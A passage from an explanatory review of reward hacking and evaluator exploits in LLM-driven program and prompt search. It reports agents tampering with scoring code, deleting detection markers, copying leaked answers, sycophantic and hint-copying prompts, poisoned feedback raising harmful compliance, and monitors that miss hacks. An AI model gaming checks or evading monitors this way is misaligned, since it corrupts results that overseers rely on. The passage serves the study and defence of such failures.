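To catch such tricks early, the developers added a critique agent, a language model that reads the experiment before the search starts. Its prompt describes the tricks they had already seen. The agent was good at spotting these, but new ones still commonly emerged during the search. One participant said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study relies on interviews and discussion threads and doesn't count the tricks, so it can't show what share of the experiments they affected or how many the critique agent prevented.

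The mathematicians dealt with this by running short trial searches, looking at what the best programs had constructed, closing the loophole and starting again. They often repeated this several times before running a search that lasted days.

Making a score more informative can create a new mismatch between the score and the goal. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. Almost no candidate did this with fewer cuts than usual, so the score couldn't guide the search. The participant asked about partial credit and thought it natural to reward slicing most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case".

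Whether this matters depends on the size of the penalty for missed edges. Suppose the score is the number of cuts plus $\lambda$ times the share of edges missed, and lower is better. With $\lambda = 10$, five cuts that miss 1% of the edges score 5.1 and beat six cuts that miss none. If the shape has 1,000 edges, five cuts that miss a single edge score $5 + \lambda/1000$, so the complete set of six wins only if $\lambda$ is above 1,000. The developers therefore proposed a high penalty, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions without returning one at the end.

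### A compression policy that kept everything

When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a *KV cache*, which can take up as much memory as the model. A compression policy decides which entries to keep. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each candidate policy had to discard 83% of the cache, and the evaluator then measured how well the model answered questions about the text.

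Two of the searches reported a score of 95.6, the same as with the full cache. In both programs, a line that should have returned only the $k$ most important tokens had lost its last few characters and returned all of them. The evaluator checked the model's answers but not the number of tokens kept, although the programs were meant to save memory. After the researchers repaired the line, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while an existing method scored 69.2. The repaired programs had to discard 88% of the cache in this test, so harsher compression accounts for some of the drop.

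An ordinary slip could have produced the same edit, so the proposer need not have understood the evaluator. Most slips make a program worse and the search discards them, but this edit raised the score, so the search kept it.

For a later search, the researchers used comments in the file to mark the part the model could edit, and left the code that selects the tokens outside it. In round 1,073 the search found a genuine policy that scored 90.7, close to the best the team had. In round 1,264 a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. This program lacked the same few characters, this time in the code that was meant to be locked. Nothing in the system enforced the restriction. OpenEvolve's standard prompt never mentioned the markers to the proposer, and the function that applied the edits accepted changes anywhere in the file.

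Poudel and colleagues write that they added a token-count check after the first failure. That check would have rejected the program from round 1,264, so it apparently wasn't active in that search. They reported the policy from round 1,073 as the search's real result. The policy the paper recommends came from a different run. At high compression, it beat the other methods they tested on two models.

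### Candidates that can reach the evaluator

Two cases from 2025 made this kind of failure widely known. In February, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels for graphics chips, with reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels weren't doing the full calculation. The company then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check, so the evaluator was timing incorrect kernels as well as correct ones.

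The other case involved the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own code. Its developers wanted it to stop making up the output of tools it hadn't run. Their evaluator used markers in the agent's logs to detect made-up output, and one version of the agent removed the markers. That version got a perfect score without solving the problem, because the evaluator found no made-up output.

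In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describe a system that evolves the harness of a coding agent. It normally runs each evaluation in an isolated container and restores the scoring files after every edit. When they deliberately removed these protections, the agent immediately tampered with the scoring program, and the run reported 100% on every measure. An agent's own tests also need protection, since the easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it. Yu and colleagues therefore check that every test in the parent version still exists in the child.

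### How one inflated candidate takes over a search

An evaluator flaw does more harm in a search than in a single test, because the candidate that exploits it becomes a parent. In the earlier GEPA example, candidates A, B and C each led on at least one of four tasks. Suppose a fourth candidate exploits a flaw and scores 1.0 on every task. GEPA would then pick it as the parent every time, because it leads on all four, and the useful instructions in A, B and C would drop out of the search. No rewrite can beat a score of 1.0, so GEPA would also reject every new candidate until its budget ran out.

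In a large population the takeover is slower. Take 100 programs, of which $h$ exploit a flaw, and suppose a flawed program is ten times as likely to become a parent as an honest one. The chance that the next parent is flawed is

$$P = \frac{10h}{10h + (100-h)}$$

The chance of choosing a parent with the exploit is 9% when one program has it, 53% when ten do and 91% when fifty do. Most children of such a parent inherit the exploit, because edits are usually small and a child that loses it scores lower. If the population has a fixed size, each child with the exploit also replaces a low-scoring program, which probably lacks it.

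Keeping programs on separate islands slows the spread of exploits, but high-scoring programs migrate between islands. The proposer can also copy an exploit from the programs it is shown as inspiration into an unrelated lineage. Sorting programs into bins gives more protection, because a program that exploits the evaluator replaces only the legitimate program in its own bin.

In Poudel and colleagues' searches, OpenEvolve chose parents partly by score and partly by recency, and both criteria favour a new program with an inflated score. The researchers didn't count the descendants of the program from round 1,264, so it is unclear how far the flaw spread. Deleting such a program partway through a search isn't enough, because its descendants may have the same flaw. All the surviving candidates need new scores from a corrected evaluator.

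### The search for monitors for Gemini

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and it costs far less to run than a second language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to generate and test about 2,500 designs for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The final design had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the starting one, and was about as good as the researchers' own best design.

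Some of the progress during the search wasn't real. A probe's training begins from random numbers, and some starting points work better than others, so the evaluator's score for a particular trained probe depended partly on luck as well as on the quality of the design. The researchers believe that much of the large early improvement came from this randomness, and the evolved designs did improve less on the test than they had during the search. To reduce the noise, the team had the evaluator train each design several times from different starting points.

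A companion search for prompts to test the monitors produced a more obvious failure. AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The evaluator counted a missing reply as a success, although the researchers meant to reward only prompts that got past the safeguards. They mitigated the problem by counting missing replies as failures.

Every evaluator has to assign a score to crashes and timeouts, and the safest choice is usually the worst score. This is easy to get wrong in safety research because many safety scores measure the absence of bad output, so a system that returns nothing can score well.

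Kramár and colleagues found that surprising failures like this were common. They recommend starting with a small search, checking measures that the search isn't optimising, and working out why they lag behind before running a larger search. They also recommend building evaluators that can withstand heavy optimisation. They are optimistic about automating the parts of safety research that can be measured with one or a few numbers, but setting up a good evaluator still took them a lot of work.

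### Loopholes in social rules

Laws and contracts also state a purpose imperfectly, so a model that maximises an outcome under them may find the same kind of gap. To test this, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that authorities had later closed. The researchers removed the amendments that closed the loopholes. They had models write strategies for getting the highest score, such as the most money saved on a flight, but did not ask them to look for loopholes. They then counted how many of the removed amendments addressed a loophole that the model had used.

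| Method | Changes the model's weights? | Amendments matched | Strategies that match an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | No | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Repeated prompting with a growing list of closed loopholes | No | 42.8% | 79.3% |
| Evolutionary search over text | No | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 61.3% | 90.9% |

The paper's main result is for reinforcement learning, but searching over text alone found about half of the loopholes. Repeated sampling did as well as evolutionary search, as it has on some other problems. All of these loopholes are public, so the models may have remembered some of them. Memory is a less likely explanation in 20 invented worlds, where the two methods each found about 60% of the planted loopholes. However, a language model wrote those loopholes, following familiar patterns.

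In a simulation of airline ticket rules, one strategy was to book a cheaper flight that connected at the real destination and skip the last leg. The score rewarded arriving and saving money and deducted points for penalties, which the strategy also tried to avoid. The airline had not meant to sell that journey at that price. Models often refused when the researchers asked them directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. In text optimisation, the request is also to maximise a score, so refusals are unlikely to prevent this kind of exploit.

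Closing loopholes one at a time didn't end the problem either. Each time a strategy worked, the simulation added a rule against it. In five environments that ran for 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, the best scores levelled off early, but new loopholes kept appearing. Many later strategies used the same mechanism as an earlier one, with just enough changed to comply with the wording of the new rule. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve also had to close loopholes repeatedly, although they could at least rewrite the whole evaluator.

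### When a language model gives the score

Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash both to simulate the results of each strategy and to judge whether the strategy matched an amendment. The judge agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs of strategy and amendment, while two people labelling the same pairs agreed with each other on only 83. The judge occasionally classified a strategy as exploiting a loophole when the strategy did exactly what the amendment required.

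A judge with 93% accuracy on those 100 pairs can still be wrong about most of the candidates it approves in a search. Half of the pairs were ones the judge had called matches, and good candidates are much rarer than that in most searches. Suppose 5% of rewrites are real improvements and a judge is right 93% of the time about good and bad rewrites alike. Out of 1,000 rewrites, it would approve about 47 of the 50 good ones and about 67 of the 950 others.

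The study also had the judge rate strategies from 1 to 4 on several qualities. On the real regulations, evolutionary search got the highest rating for severity (2.95, compared with 1.93 for reinforcement learning), but its feasibility rating was much lower than reinforcement learning's (1.91 compared with 2.80). Liu and colleagues attribute the low feasibility to invented details about how the institutions work. The severity rating measured how serious a strategy would be if it worked, so a search that maximised severity alone would have favoured strategies that couldn't work.

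Asking a judge narrower questions reduces this risk. In the simulator, the model only translated each plan into actions from a set list and applied fixed rules to work out the consequences. People accepted 89.8% of its translations as reasonable. A search could still exploit the remaining tenth, but a person can check a list of actions more easily than a general impression.

### A perfect security score

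Yu and colleagues scored coding agents on function (the agent's code passes its tests) and security (a known attack on the code fails). In one variant of their search, the proposer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new harness that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. This search reached 100% on both measures over the 30 search tasks. The original harness produced working, secure code on 46.7% of them.

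When the researchers read the winning agent's code, they found that it wasn't secure. All the protections were in place, so the agent hadn't edited the grader. Each security test only checks that one known attack fails, but the researchers wanted code without the underlying weakness. Detailed error messages could help an agent block that attack without fixing the weakness, although the paper doesn't describe exactly what the agent did. The paper also reports no score on new tasks for this variant, so the evidence is the researchers' reading of the code.

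The paper does give held-out scores for other searches. The table shows each one's security gain over the original harness, in percentage points. Each of the 30 tasks accounts for 3.3 points, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Search | Search tasks | New tasks, familiar types of bug | New tasks, unfamiliar types of bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, scored on function | +3.3 | −6.7 | −3.4 |
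| Meta-Harness, scored on security | +13.3 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Meta-Harness, scored on both | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both in one score | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness, both kept separate | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain had already vanished on new tasks with familiar types of bug, which points to overfitting, although Yu and colleagues present the losses mainly as a failure to cope with unfamiliar bugs. They traced the problem to assumptions in its code. One version assumed that every bug was a program reading past the end of its memory while decoding text, and another that every bug was a write past the end. These guesses were right often enough on the search tasks to raise the score.

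Harmony Harness kept more than half of its gain. It maintains several harnesses that balance function and security differently, and it regularly moves fixes that suit only one benchmark out of the general code. It also plans a workflow for each task, so the separate scores account for only part of its advantage.

A security score can also rise because the code does less, since a program that doesn't work may offer little to attack. On BaxBench, a set of web programming tasks, the Meta-Harness search that was scored only on security raised security from 50.0% to 67.9% on the search tasks, but the share of working programs fell from 60.7% to 50.0%. The share that were both working and secure rose only from 42.9% to 46.4%, or one more task out of 28. A safety score is hard to interpret without a measure of usefulness on the same tasks.

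### Properties that no score measures

Every evaluator leaves something out, and selection affects the missing properties indirectly. Suppose a measured score $S$ and an unmeasured property $U$ vary across candidates with correlation $\rho$ and standard deviations $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_U$. If the relationship is roughly linear, choosing a candidate that scores $d$ above average changes the unmeasured property by about

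$$\Delta U = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_U}{\sigma_S}\,d$$

With a correlation of −0.3 and $\sigma_U$ of 5 points, picking a candidate two standard deviations above the average score lowers the unmeasured property by about 3 points. If the same pattern held for ten rounds, the property would fall by 30 points, and the loss would not appear in any monitored metric. If the correlation were positive, the property would improve even though it was not measured.

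In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found both patterns when they optimised a chatbot's general instructions on a set of harmful requests. None of their scores was meant to measure safety. When the search maximised a helpfulness score, the share of harmful requests that the chatbot fulfilled fell from 7% to at most 5%. When it maximised a correctness score, the share rose from 8% to as much as 27%. The helpfulness score probably gave harmful answers lower marks, so maximising it also protected safety, and replacing it removed that protection. Searches normally include far fewer harmful requests, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

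The Gemini probes also got better in some ways and worse in others. The search's score left out *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. The starting design missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, an early evolved design missed 42.3% and the final one missed 11.3%. The score also left out false alarms on long, harmless inputs, which rose from zero to 1.7%. Some of this was a fair trade, because the share of attacks missed in long inputs fell from 88% to 5%. On another set of attacks, generated by an automated red-teaming system, the share missed fell from 43% to 28%. The final design was better overall, but the search's score didn't show that it was worse at catching known jailbreaks.

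Evaluators also rarely measure readability. Late in the same search, the best programs began to include comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues suspect this came from one of their own prompts, which had asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. The comments didn't affect the error rate, so selection didn't favour programs without them.

In the security experiments, when Meta-Harness was scored only on whether the code worked, security on new tasks fell by 3 to 7 points. That is a difference of one or two tasks out of 30, so it is weak evidence of a real decline. It does suggest that security won't reliably improve just because an agent gets better at writing working code.

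### When someone corrupts the feedback on purpose

The failures so far came from unintended design flaws, but an optimiser may also take its data or scores from people who want it to fail. A company might optimise a chatbot's instructions on customers' messages that its staff can't read for privacy reasons, or buy its scores from an outside service. Zhao and colleagues compared attackers who control the queries with attackers who control the feedback.

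Harmful queries alone did no damage when the helpfulness score was uncorrupted, and the share of harmful requests that the chatbot fulfilled fell from 7% to 5%. When the researchers corrupted the score, the chatbot fulfilled up to 54% of the harmful requests in a separate test. The optimiser followed the corrupted score even though its instructions were still to improve helpfulness. A second optimiser that works differently reached 53%. With the correctness score, harmful queries raised the share to 27% even though the feedback was uncorrupted, so how the two kinds of attack compare depends on what the score covers.

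Attackers may not need access to the real scores. In a weaker attack, they sent the optimiser false feedback along with the queries, and the chatbot fulfilled up to 30% of harmful requests. A simple defence marks where each query begins and ends, so the optimiser can distinguish customers' text from genuine feedback. It reduced the rate to 15% without lowering the helpfulness score. In a separate test without the defence, where only a tenth of the queries came from the attacker, the chatbot fulfilled 18% of harmful requests.

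Each percentage is the worst result from 50 rounds of optimisation, so chance inflates the smaller ones. With 300 test requests and a true rate of 7%, the highest of 50 independent measurements would be about 10%. The 15% that remained with the defence is higher, so the attack probably still had some effect.

The defence also addresses only the weaker attack. Marking the queries helps the optimiser see which text is genuine feedback, but it doesn't help if the genuine feedback is false. For that case, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating when they disagree, but they haven't tested this. It would work only if at least one of the scores outside the attacker's control measured safety.

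## Can people read the optimised text and catch a bad strategy?

When a search exploits a flawed evaluator, the exploit ends up in the artefact, and people can read the artefact before they use it. Biddulph and Carroll argue that this gives prompt optimisation a safety advantage over reinforcement learning. Their argument has three premises:

1. The search changes only the prompt, so whatever it learns is in the prompt.
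2. To make the executor follow a new strategy, the prompt has to describe that strategy.
3. People and language models can read the prompt and edit it.

If all three are true, reward hacking that comes from an optimised prompt should be easier to find and remove than reward hacking trained into a model's weights. The complaints prompt that tells the executor to name all three categories every time is an easy case, because anyone who reads that instruction can see the problem and delete it.

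The first premise holds by design because the search does not change the executor's weights. Biddulph and Carroll tested the other two premises in three environments where they had deliberately built a flaw into the score.

### Three flawed scores

In the *hints* environment, the executor answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and only that wrong answer earns a point. The other questions are scored normally, with a point only for the correct answer. The study used six kinds of hint, including a user who believes a particular answer is right, a black square next to one option, and a snippet of Python that appears to check the answer.

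In the *sycophancy* environment, simulated users ask about false or far-fetched ideas, such as whether the new streetlights are watching them. Summaries of past conversations show whether each user checks AI advice or trusts it blindly. With sceptical users, the executor scores well for sensible behaviour such as showing empathy, offering a realistic explanation and suggesting that they talk to someone, but with trusting users, its score depends only on how strongly it agrees with them.

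In the *word-chain* environment, the executor must connect two words through common phrases and then list reasons why each link might be invalid. A language model grades the links after reading the whole answer, including these reasons, so pointing out a weakness can lower the executor's score.

The true reward corrects these flaws. It counts only correct answers in the hints environment and applies the sensible criteria to every user in the sycophancy environment. For word chains, it averages two scores, one for the chain without commentary and one for honest self-criticism. The *hacking rate* is the share of its chances to hack that the executor took.

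Every search used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the executor and one of three much stronger models as the proposer. The table shows the prompt with the highest proxy reward for each kind of hint and for each of the other environments.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints (six prompts) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

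The bad strategies are explicit in these prompts. One instructs the executor to copy the answer from the Python snippet "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy". The sycophancy prompt divides users into believers and sceptics, and forbids the executor to debunk anything a believer suggests. The word-chain prompt instructs the executor to call every link valid and never "express doubt about your own answer".

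### Prompts compared with a trained model's reasoning

Developers already look for reward hacking by monitoring the reasoning that many models write before they answer. To compare this with reading optimised prompts, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same Qwen model on the same flawed scores with reinforcement learning. They then took cases in which a model had hacked and had GPT-5 judge whether the hack was stated in the optimised prompt, for the prompted models, or in the reasoning, for the trained models.

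Two people also judged a sample of 15 prompts and 15 pieces of reasoning from each environment. The table shows how many of each 15 stated the hack according to GPT-5 and the two people, in that order.

| Environment | Optimised prompts | Trained models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | 15, 15, 15 | 13, 12, 11 |
| Sycophancy | 8, 11, 11 | 2, 1, 4 |
| Word chains | 9, 8, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |

About half of the sample came from models that hacked less than 60% of the time, and a prompt that causes little hacking may not contain a hack. The difference between prompts and reasoning is larger among models that hacked often. When the word-chain prompts came from proposers instructed to look for hacks, GPT-5 found the hack stated in 93% of cases, compared with 1% for the trained models' reasoning. The difference is small in the hints environment because Qwen tends to mention the hint in its reasoning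 even before training.

The reasoning reveals so little because these hacks are simple. A model can decide to agree with a trusting user without writing down any steps. Reasoning is also harder to interpret than prompts. One trained model wrote that the user thought the answer was A and that it needed to understand why, then answered A without ever giving the user's belief as its reason. When Biddulph and Carroll repeated the judging with Claude Opus 5, it disagreed with GPT-5 on 18% of the reasoning but only 4% of the prompts. For the models that hacked most often in the sycophancy environment, Claude's verdicts would raise the figure for reasoning from 45% to about 75%, still clearly below the figure for prompts.

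Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that need no written reasoning, so the comparison favours prompts. To get around a set of software tests, a model usually has to plan, and its plan appears in its reasoning. For hacks like that, Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to be about as easy to monitor as reasoning. The advantage they found therefore applies mainly to behaviour such as flattery and overconfidence, which is still worth catching because it is hard to detect in other ways.

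Most of the prompts also came from searches in which the proposer was asked to write any reward hacks into the prompt. Without that request, the proposers seemed less likely to suggest hacks, and only one search in each of the sycophancy and word-chain environments reached a hacking rate above 60%. The prompts from that word-chain search stated the hack in 32% of cases. One search is weak evidence, but this one is closer to how companies optimise prompts than the searches behind the 93% figure are. In the hints environment, the request made almost no difference to how often the prompts stated the hack.

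GPT-5 also had the advantage of a detailed description of the hack it was looking for. When Biddulph and Carroll gave it only a general instruction to flag anything suspicious, it sometimes flagged behaviour that they considered acceptable. The results therefore show that a monitor can confirm a suspicion, but are weaker evidence of whether it would find an exploit nobody had thought of.

Finding the hack in a prompt also doesn't prove that the executor follows it. Among prompts with a hacking rate of 20% or less, GPT-5 flagged only 4% in the sycophancy environment and 5% in the word-chain environment, but 54% in the hints environment. Most of the prompts flagged in the hints environment did tell the executor to hack, by repeating an answer from earlier in the conversation. But the user's message asked it not to stick to that answer, and Qwen often obeyed the user. Removing that sentence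 from the user's messages raised one prompt's average reward from 0.69 to 0.87.

### Editing the hack out

Developers can remove a hack from an optimised prompt by deleting the paragraph that contains it, whereas a trained model that has learned a hack usually has to be trained again, with no guarantee that the hack will disappear. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro edit the prompts in place of a person. They gave it a description of the hack and asked it to leave everything else unchanged. In all three environments, proxy reward and the hacking rate fell and true reward rose.

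The word-chain results also show how much the editor needs to know:

| Word-chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| As optimised | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of this hack | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited with a general definition of hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

With the general definition, Gemini didn't remove instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", because it hadn't been told that every user asks for a critique. The general definition worked about as well as the specific one in the other two environments, where the hacks look wrong to almost any reader. The third premise therefore holds only if the reader knows what the text is for. For example, a reader won't see anything wrong with the shop's rule that refunds for late parcels go to delivery unless they know that only the billing staff can issue refunds.

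Even the better-informed edit left a hacking rate of 25%, partly because the remaining wording can still encourage the hack. In the hints environment, a prompt that described the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy environment, a list of recommended jargon, including "Quantum" and "RFID", was enough to make the executor support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would probably notice such odd phrases and delete them. That's plausible for a page of text, but their experiments used a model as the editor.

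They also say the editing preserves legitimate gains, but some prompts have very little to preserve. One shortened hints prompt contained only the hack and a rule for formatting the answer, so the edited version was a single sentence stating that rule.

### Making a prompt short enough to check

A prompt is harder to read carefully when most of it has no effect. The winning prompts in Lumer and colleagues' research-agent study ran to 3,611 words. The answer key in them was easy to see, but a reader could easily have missed a subtle instruction.

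In Biddulph and Carroll's method for shortening prompts, Gemini 3 Pro first divides the prompt into removable pieces, such as a sentence, an example or a heading. In each of 20 rounds, Gemini receives the earlier attempts and their scores and proposes five more combinations of pieces to delete. The method keeps the versions with the best trade-offs between length and reward. Apart from small grammar repairs, it only deletes text, so it can't replace a plainly worded hack with a disguised one.

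In every environment, prompts could be shortened by more than half and still keep at least 95% of their reward and state the hack as often as before. The best word-chain prompt went from 1,787 characters to 663, and its proxy reward rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.65. It lost most of its advice on finding links but kept the instruction to call every link valid. The shortened prompts give a reader some evidence about which instructions matter.

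Collecting that evidence this way can take ten times the rollout budget of the search that produced the prompt, because scoring 100 shortened versions on 100 validation tasks each takes up to 10,000 rollouts.

### What a prompt can leave out

Some of the shortened hints prompts give the executor no instructions for questions without a hint. It still answers them normally, because it would do so without a prompt. A prompt can likewise omit a bad habit that the executor already has, which is the main weakness of the second premise.

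Reading an optimised prompt reveals what the search added to the model's behaviour, but not what the model was already doing. Biddulph and Carroll ran into this problem in an earlier version of the word-chain environment, where users asked for a critical assessment in vaguer terms. Qwen rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the optimised prompts didn't have to discourage self-criticism. They made the users' requests more forceful to give the search something to change. A company whose model already flatters its users could get a high proxy score, read an innocent prompt and conclude that there was no problem.

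Instructions that are harmless on their own can also cause problems together. Some prompts from that earlier version told the executor never to use a weak link and always to make the chain three words long. When it couldn't do both, it typically used a weak link without saying so.

Wahi describes a production system in which an LLM judge checked another model's explanations of its findings. When a rewritten prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The new wording may well have looked like an improvement to anyone reading the prompt, since professional vocabulary isn't suspicious. Wahi treats reviewing a prompt change and reviewing the resulting outputs as separate checks, because a change that looks reasonable can still have the wrong effect.

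The second premise also depends on how the search generates text. Some optimisers choose individual tokens by their effect on the score and produce strings that work but that readers can't understand. GEPA's prompts are readable because its proposer writes ordinary language. That could change if a company rejected every prompt its monitor flagged and continued the search, because it would be selecting for hacks that the monitor misses.

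### Reading what a trained model has learned

In two of the three environments, no prompt matched the trained models' reward, although training took roughly 20 to 160 times as many rollouts. A company that needs the extra performance will still train its model, so the prompt will contain only part of what the system has learned.

Biddulph and Carroll suggest using prompt optimisation to study the training in that case. They first train a copy of the executor, the *teacher*, with reinforcement learning until it stops improving. GEPA then optimises a prompt for the untrained executor. For each example, the proposer also sees the teacher's answer and score, and is asked to match the teacher as closely as possible. If this works, the prompt describes what the teacher learned.

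The teacher raised the average proxy reward on word chains by 0.18 and had no clear effect in the other two environments. Also showing the proposer the teacher's reasoning never significantly helped, so the method can be used on models whose reasoning is missing or unreadable. If the resulting prompt reveals a hack, developers can correct the score before they train the next model. In the word-chain environment, for example, they could remove the commentary from each answer before the grader reads it.

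However, a prompt can match the teacher's score by using a different strategy, and a prompt with a lower score may have missed a strategy. In online discussions of the paper, one commentator proposed repeating the search from different random starting points to see whether the prompts agree. The commentator also suggested comparing the internal activity of the trained model with that of the prompted one. Interpretability tools could describe the difference, which the proposer could then use to improve the prompt. Developers normally avoid training a model against such tools because the model may learn to evade them. The commentator argued that this search would instead reward using the tools accurately, because their output would help the proposer write a better prompt.

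Another commentator suggested training the edited prompt's behaviour into the model's weights, so that the model wouldn't have to process a long prompt every time. The prompt would then be only a record of what the developers intended, and deleting a sentence from it would no longer change what the model does.

### Does the argument extend to programs?

Biddulph and Carroll expect similar benefits when a search optimises programs that call language models, but they tested only prompts. The second premise is much weaker for code. A prompt affects the executor through its meaning, so a new strategy usually has to appear in words, whereas a program can exploit a flaw without describing it anywhere. In Poudel and colleagues' search for ways to compress a model's cache, the exploit was a few missing characters at the end of one line.

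Short programs can be hard to understand too. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined programs from FunSearch, whose developers had described its output as tending to be interpretable. The programs choose a bin for each arriving item, with the goal of using as few bins as possible. The easiest one to read is a list of eleven conditions, and deleting five of them doesn't change the result. It amounts to putting the item in a bin if that would leave at most 7 units of space, and otherwise in the first bin that would have more than 21 left.

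Another program has only a few lines, but one of them makes each bin's score depend on the score of the bin before it. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the program's behaviour from the code alone and needed several sets of experiments. They then wrote a simpler rule, with two adjustable numbers, that performed better, so the problem didn't require such obscure code.

A search also produces many programs. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) showed eight engineers and researchers a finished ShinkaEvolve run with 50 programs. All of them could read code well, but they couldn't tell from the code and scores what strategy each program used. One complained that there was a lot of information and none of it helped. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve avoided the problem by judging what their programs constructed instead of reading a thousand lines of code.

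Language models could read the text instead, but they also seem to find large programs harder. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking on programming-contest problems, GPT-5 had one false positive on the unambiguous problems and missed no known hacks. The paper notes that other researchers have had less success with larger codebases. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a result in which an LLM judge identified malicious repairs to real software with 55.4% accuracy. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time if half of the repairs were malicious.

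Plain-language summaries might help. Two participants in Liang and colleagues' study found the proposer's short descriptions of its edits more useful than anything else on the screen. The team then built a tool that puts such explanations first, and in a test with 12 people it improved their understanding of a search. But a proposer's description covers what an edit was meant to do, so it probably wouldn't have mentioned the missing characters in the compression program.

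## Which safeguards work, and how far?

Reading the winning text can expose an exploit, but by then the search may have used its whole budget on that exploit. Other safeguards work earlier, but each addresses only some of the four failures: lucky selection, overfitting, evaluator flaws and scoring the wrong thing.

### Before the run

Some exploits succeed because the evaluator scores an output without checking that it is valid. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a search for a prompt that would make a model rate code the way experts do. One candidate replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, so the model wrote prose without any ratings. The evaluator filled in a 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. A constant 3 was closer to the experts' ratings than the original prompt's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search kept the broken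 prompt. A rule that rejects any answer with missing ratings would have prevented this.

Wahi's later system applies rules like this to every edit, and the language model that reviews the edits can't override them. The rules add almost no computation. In one run, proposing and reviewing edits used about 15,000 tokens, while evaluation used about 45 million.

Such rules catch only the problems someone thought to list. Wahi counts 13 interventions in about 50 rounds, but only some of them show the rules working. In six, rerunning the tests caught edits that had passed both the rules and the reviewer but lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others occurred because the proposer's instructions allowed three new examples per edit while the rule allowed one. Another seems to be the placeholder prompt, which only a human audit had caught.

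Keeping the evaluator out of the proposer's reach prevents tampering. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this in *RewardHackingAgents* on three machine-learning tasks with two small open models. Locking the scoring code alone did not stop scripted attacks from training on the test data, and blocking access to the test data alone did not stop them from changing the scoring code. Only the two protections together stopped both attacks.

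Agents not told to cheat still edited the scoring code in half of their runs, though some of those edits may have been mistakes rather than attempts to cheat. Both protections together lengthened runs by only about 2% when the agent changed nothing, but locking the scoring code lengthened them by 25–31% with active agents.

Locking the evaluator doesn't help if agents can find the answers elsewhere. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents opened files left over from previous evaluations, copied the expected answers and passed all 47 test cases. Without those files or any tools, the same instructions passed 32. One of the 47 expected answers was a mistake that no honest agent would have given, which exposed the cheating. Wahi now plants impossible cases like this, called *canary cases*, so that a perfect score means the answers have leaked. This uses up one test case and won't catch an agent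 that deliberately fails the canary.

A short trial run can reveal evaluator flaws that are easy to find. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve relied on such trials, and on a critique agent that read each experiment first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers a way to predict which flaw a model will exploit first. The researchers trained a small model against LLM judges that accept some worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. Before training, they measured how often the model wrote each kind of worthless answer ($p$) and how often the judge accepted it ($a$). In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest $pa$. Using $a$ alone predicted the first flaw in only six of those runs. The researchers had taught the model to write worthless answers, because it almost never did so naturally.

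Their experiments used reinforcement learning, but in a text search $pa$ is also the chance that any one candidate exploits the flaw. If 0.5% of rewrites contain some odd pattern and the evaluator wrongly accepts 60% of those, $pa$ is 0.3%. If candidates are independent, a trial of 50 has a 14% chance of exposing the flaw, while a full search of 1,000 has a 95% chance. A clean trial is therefore weak evidence that a long search will stay clean. Running the evaluator on some hand-written cheating candidates helps because it tests $a$ directly, without waiting for the proposer to find the trick.

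### During the run

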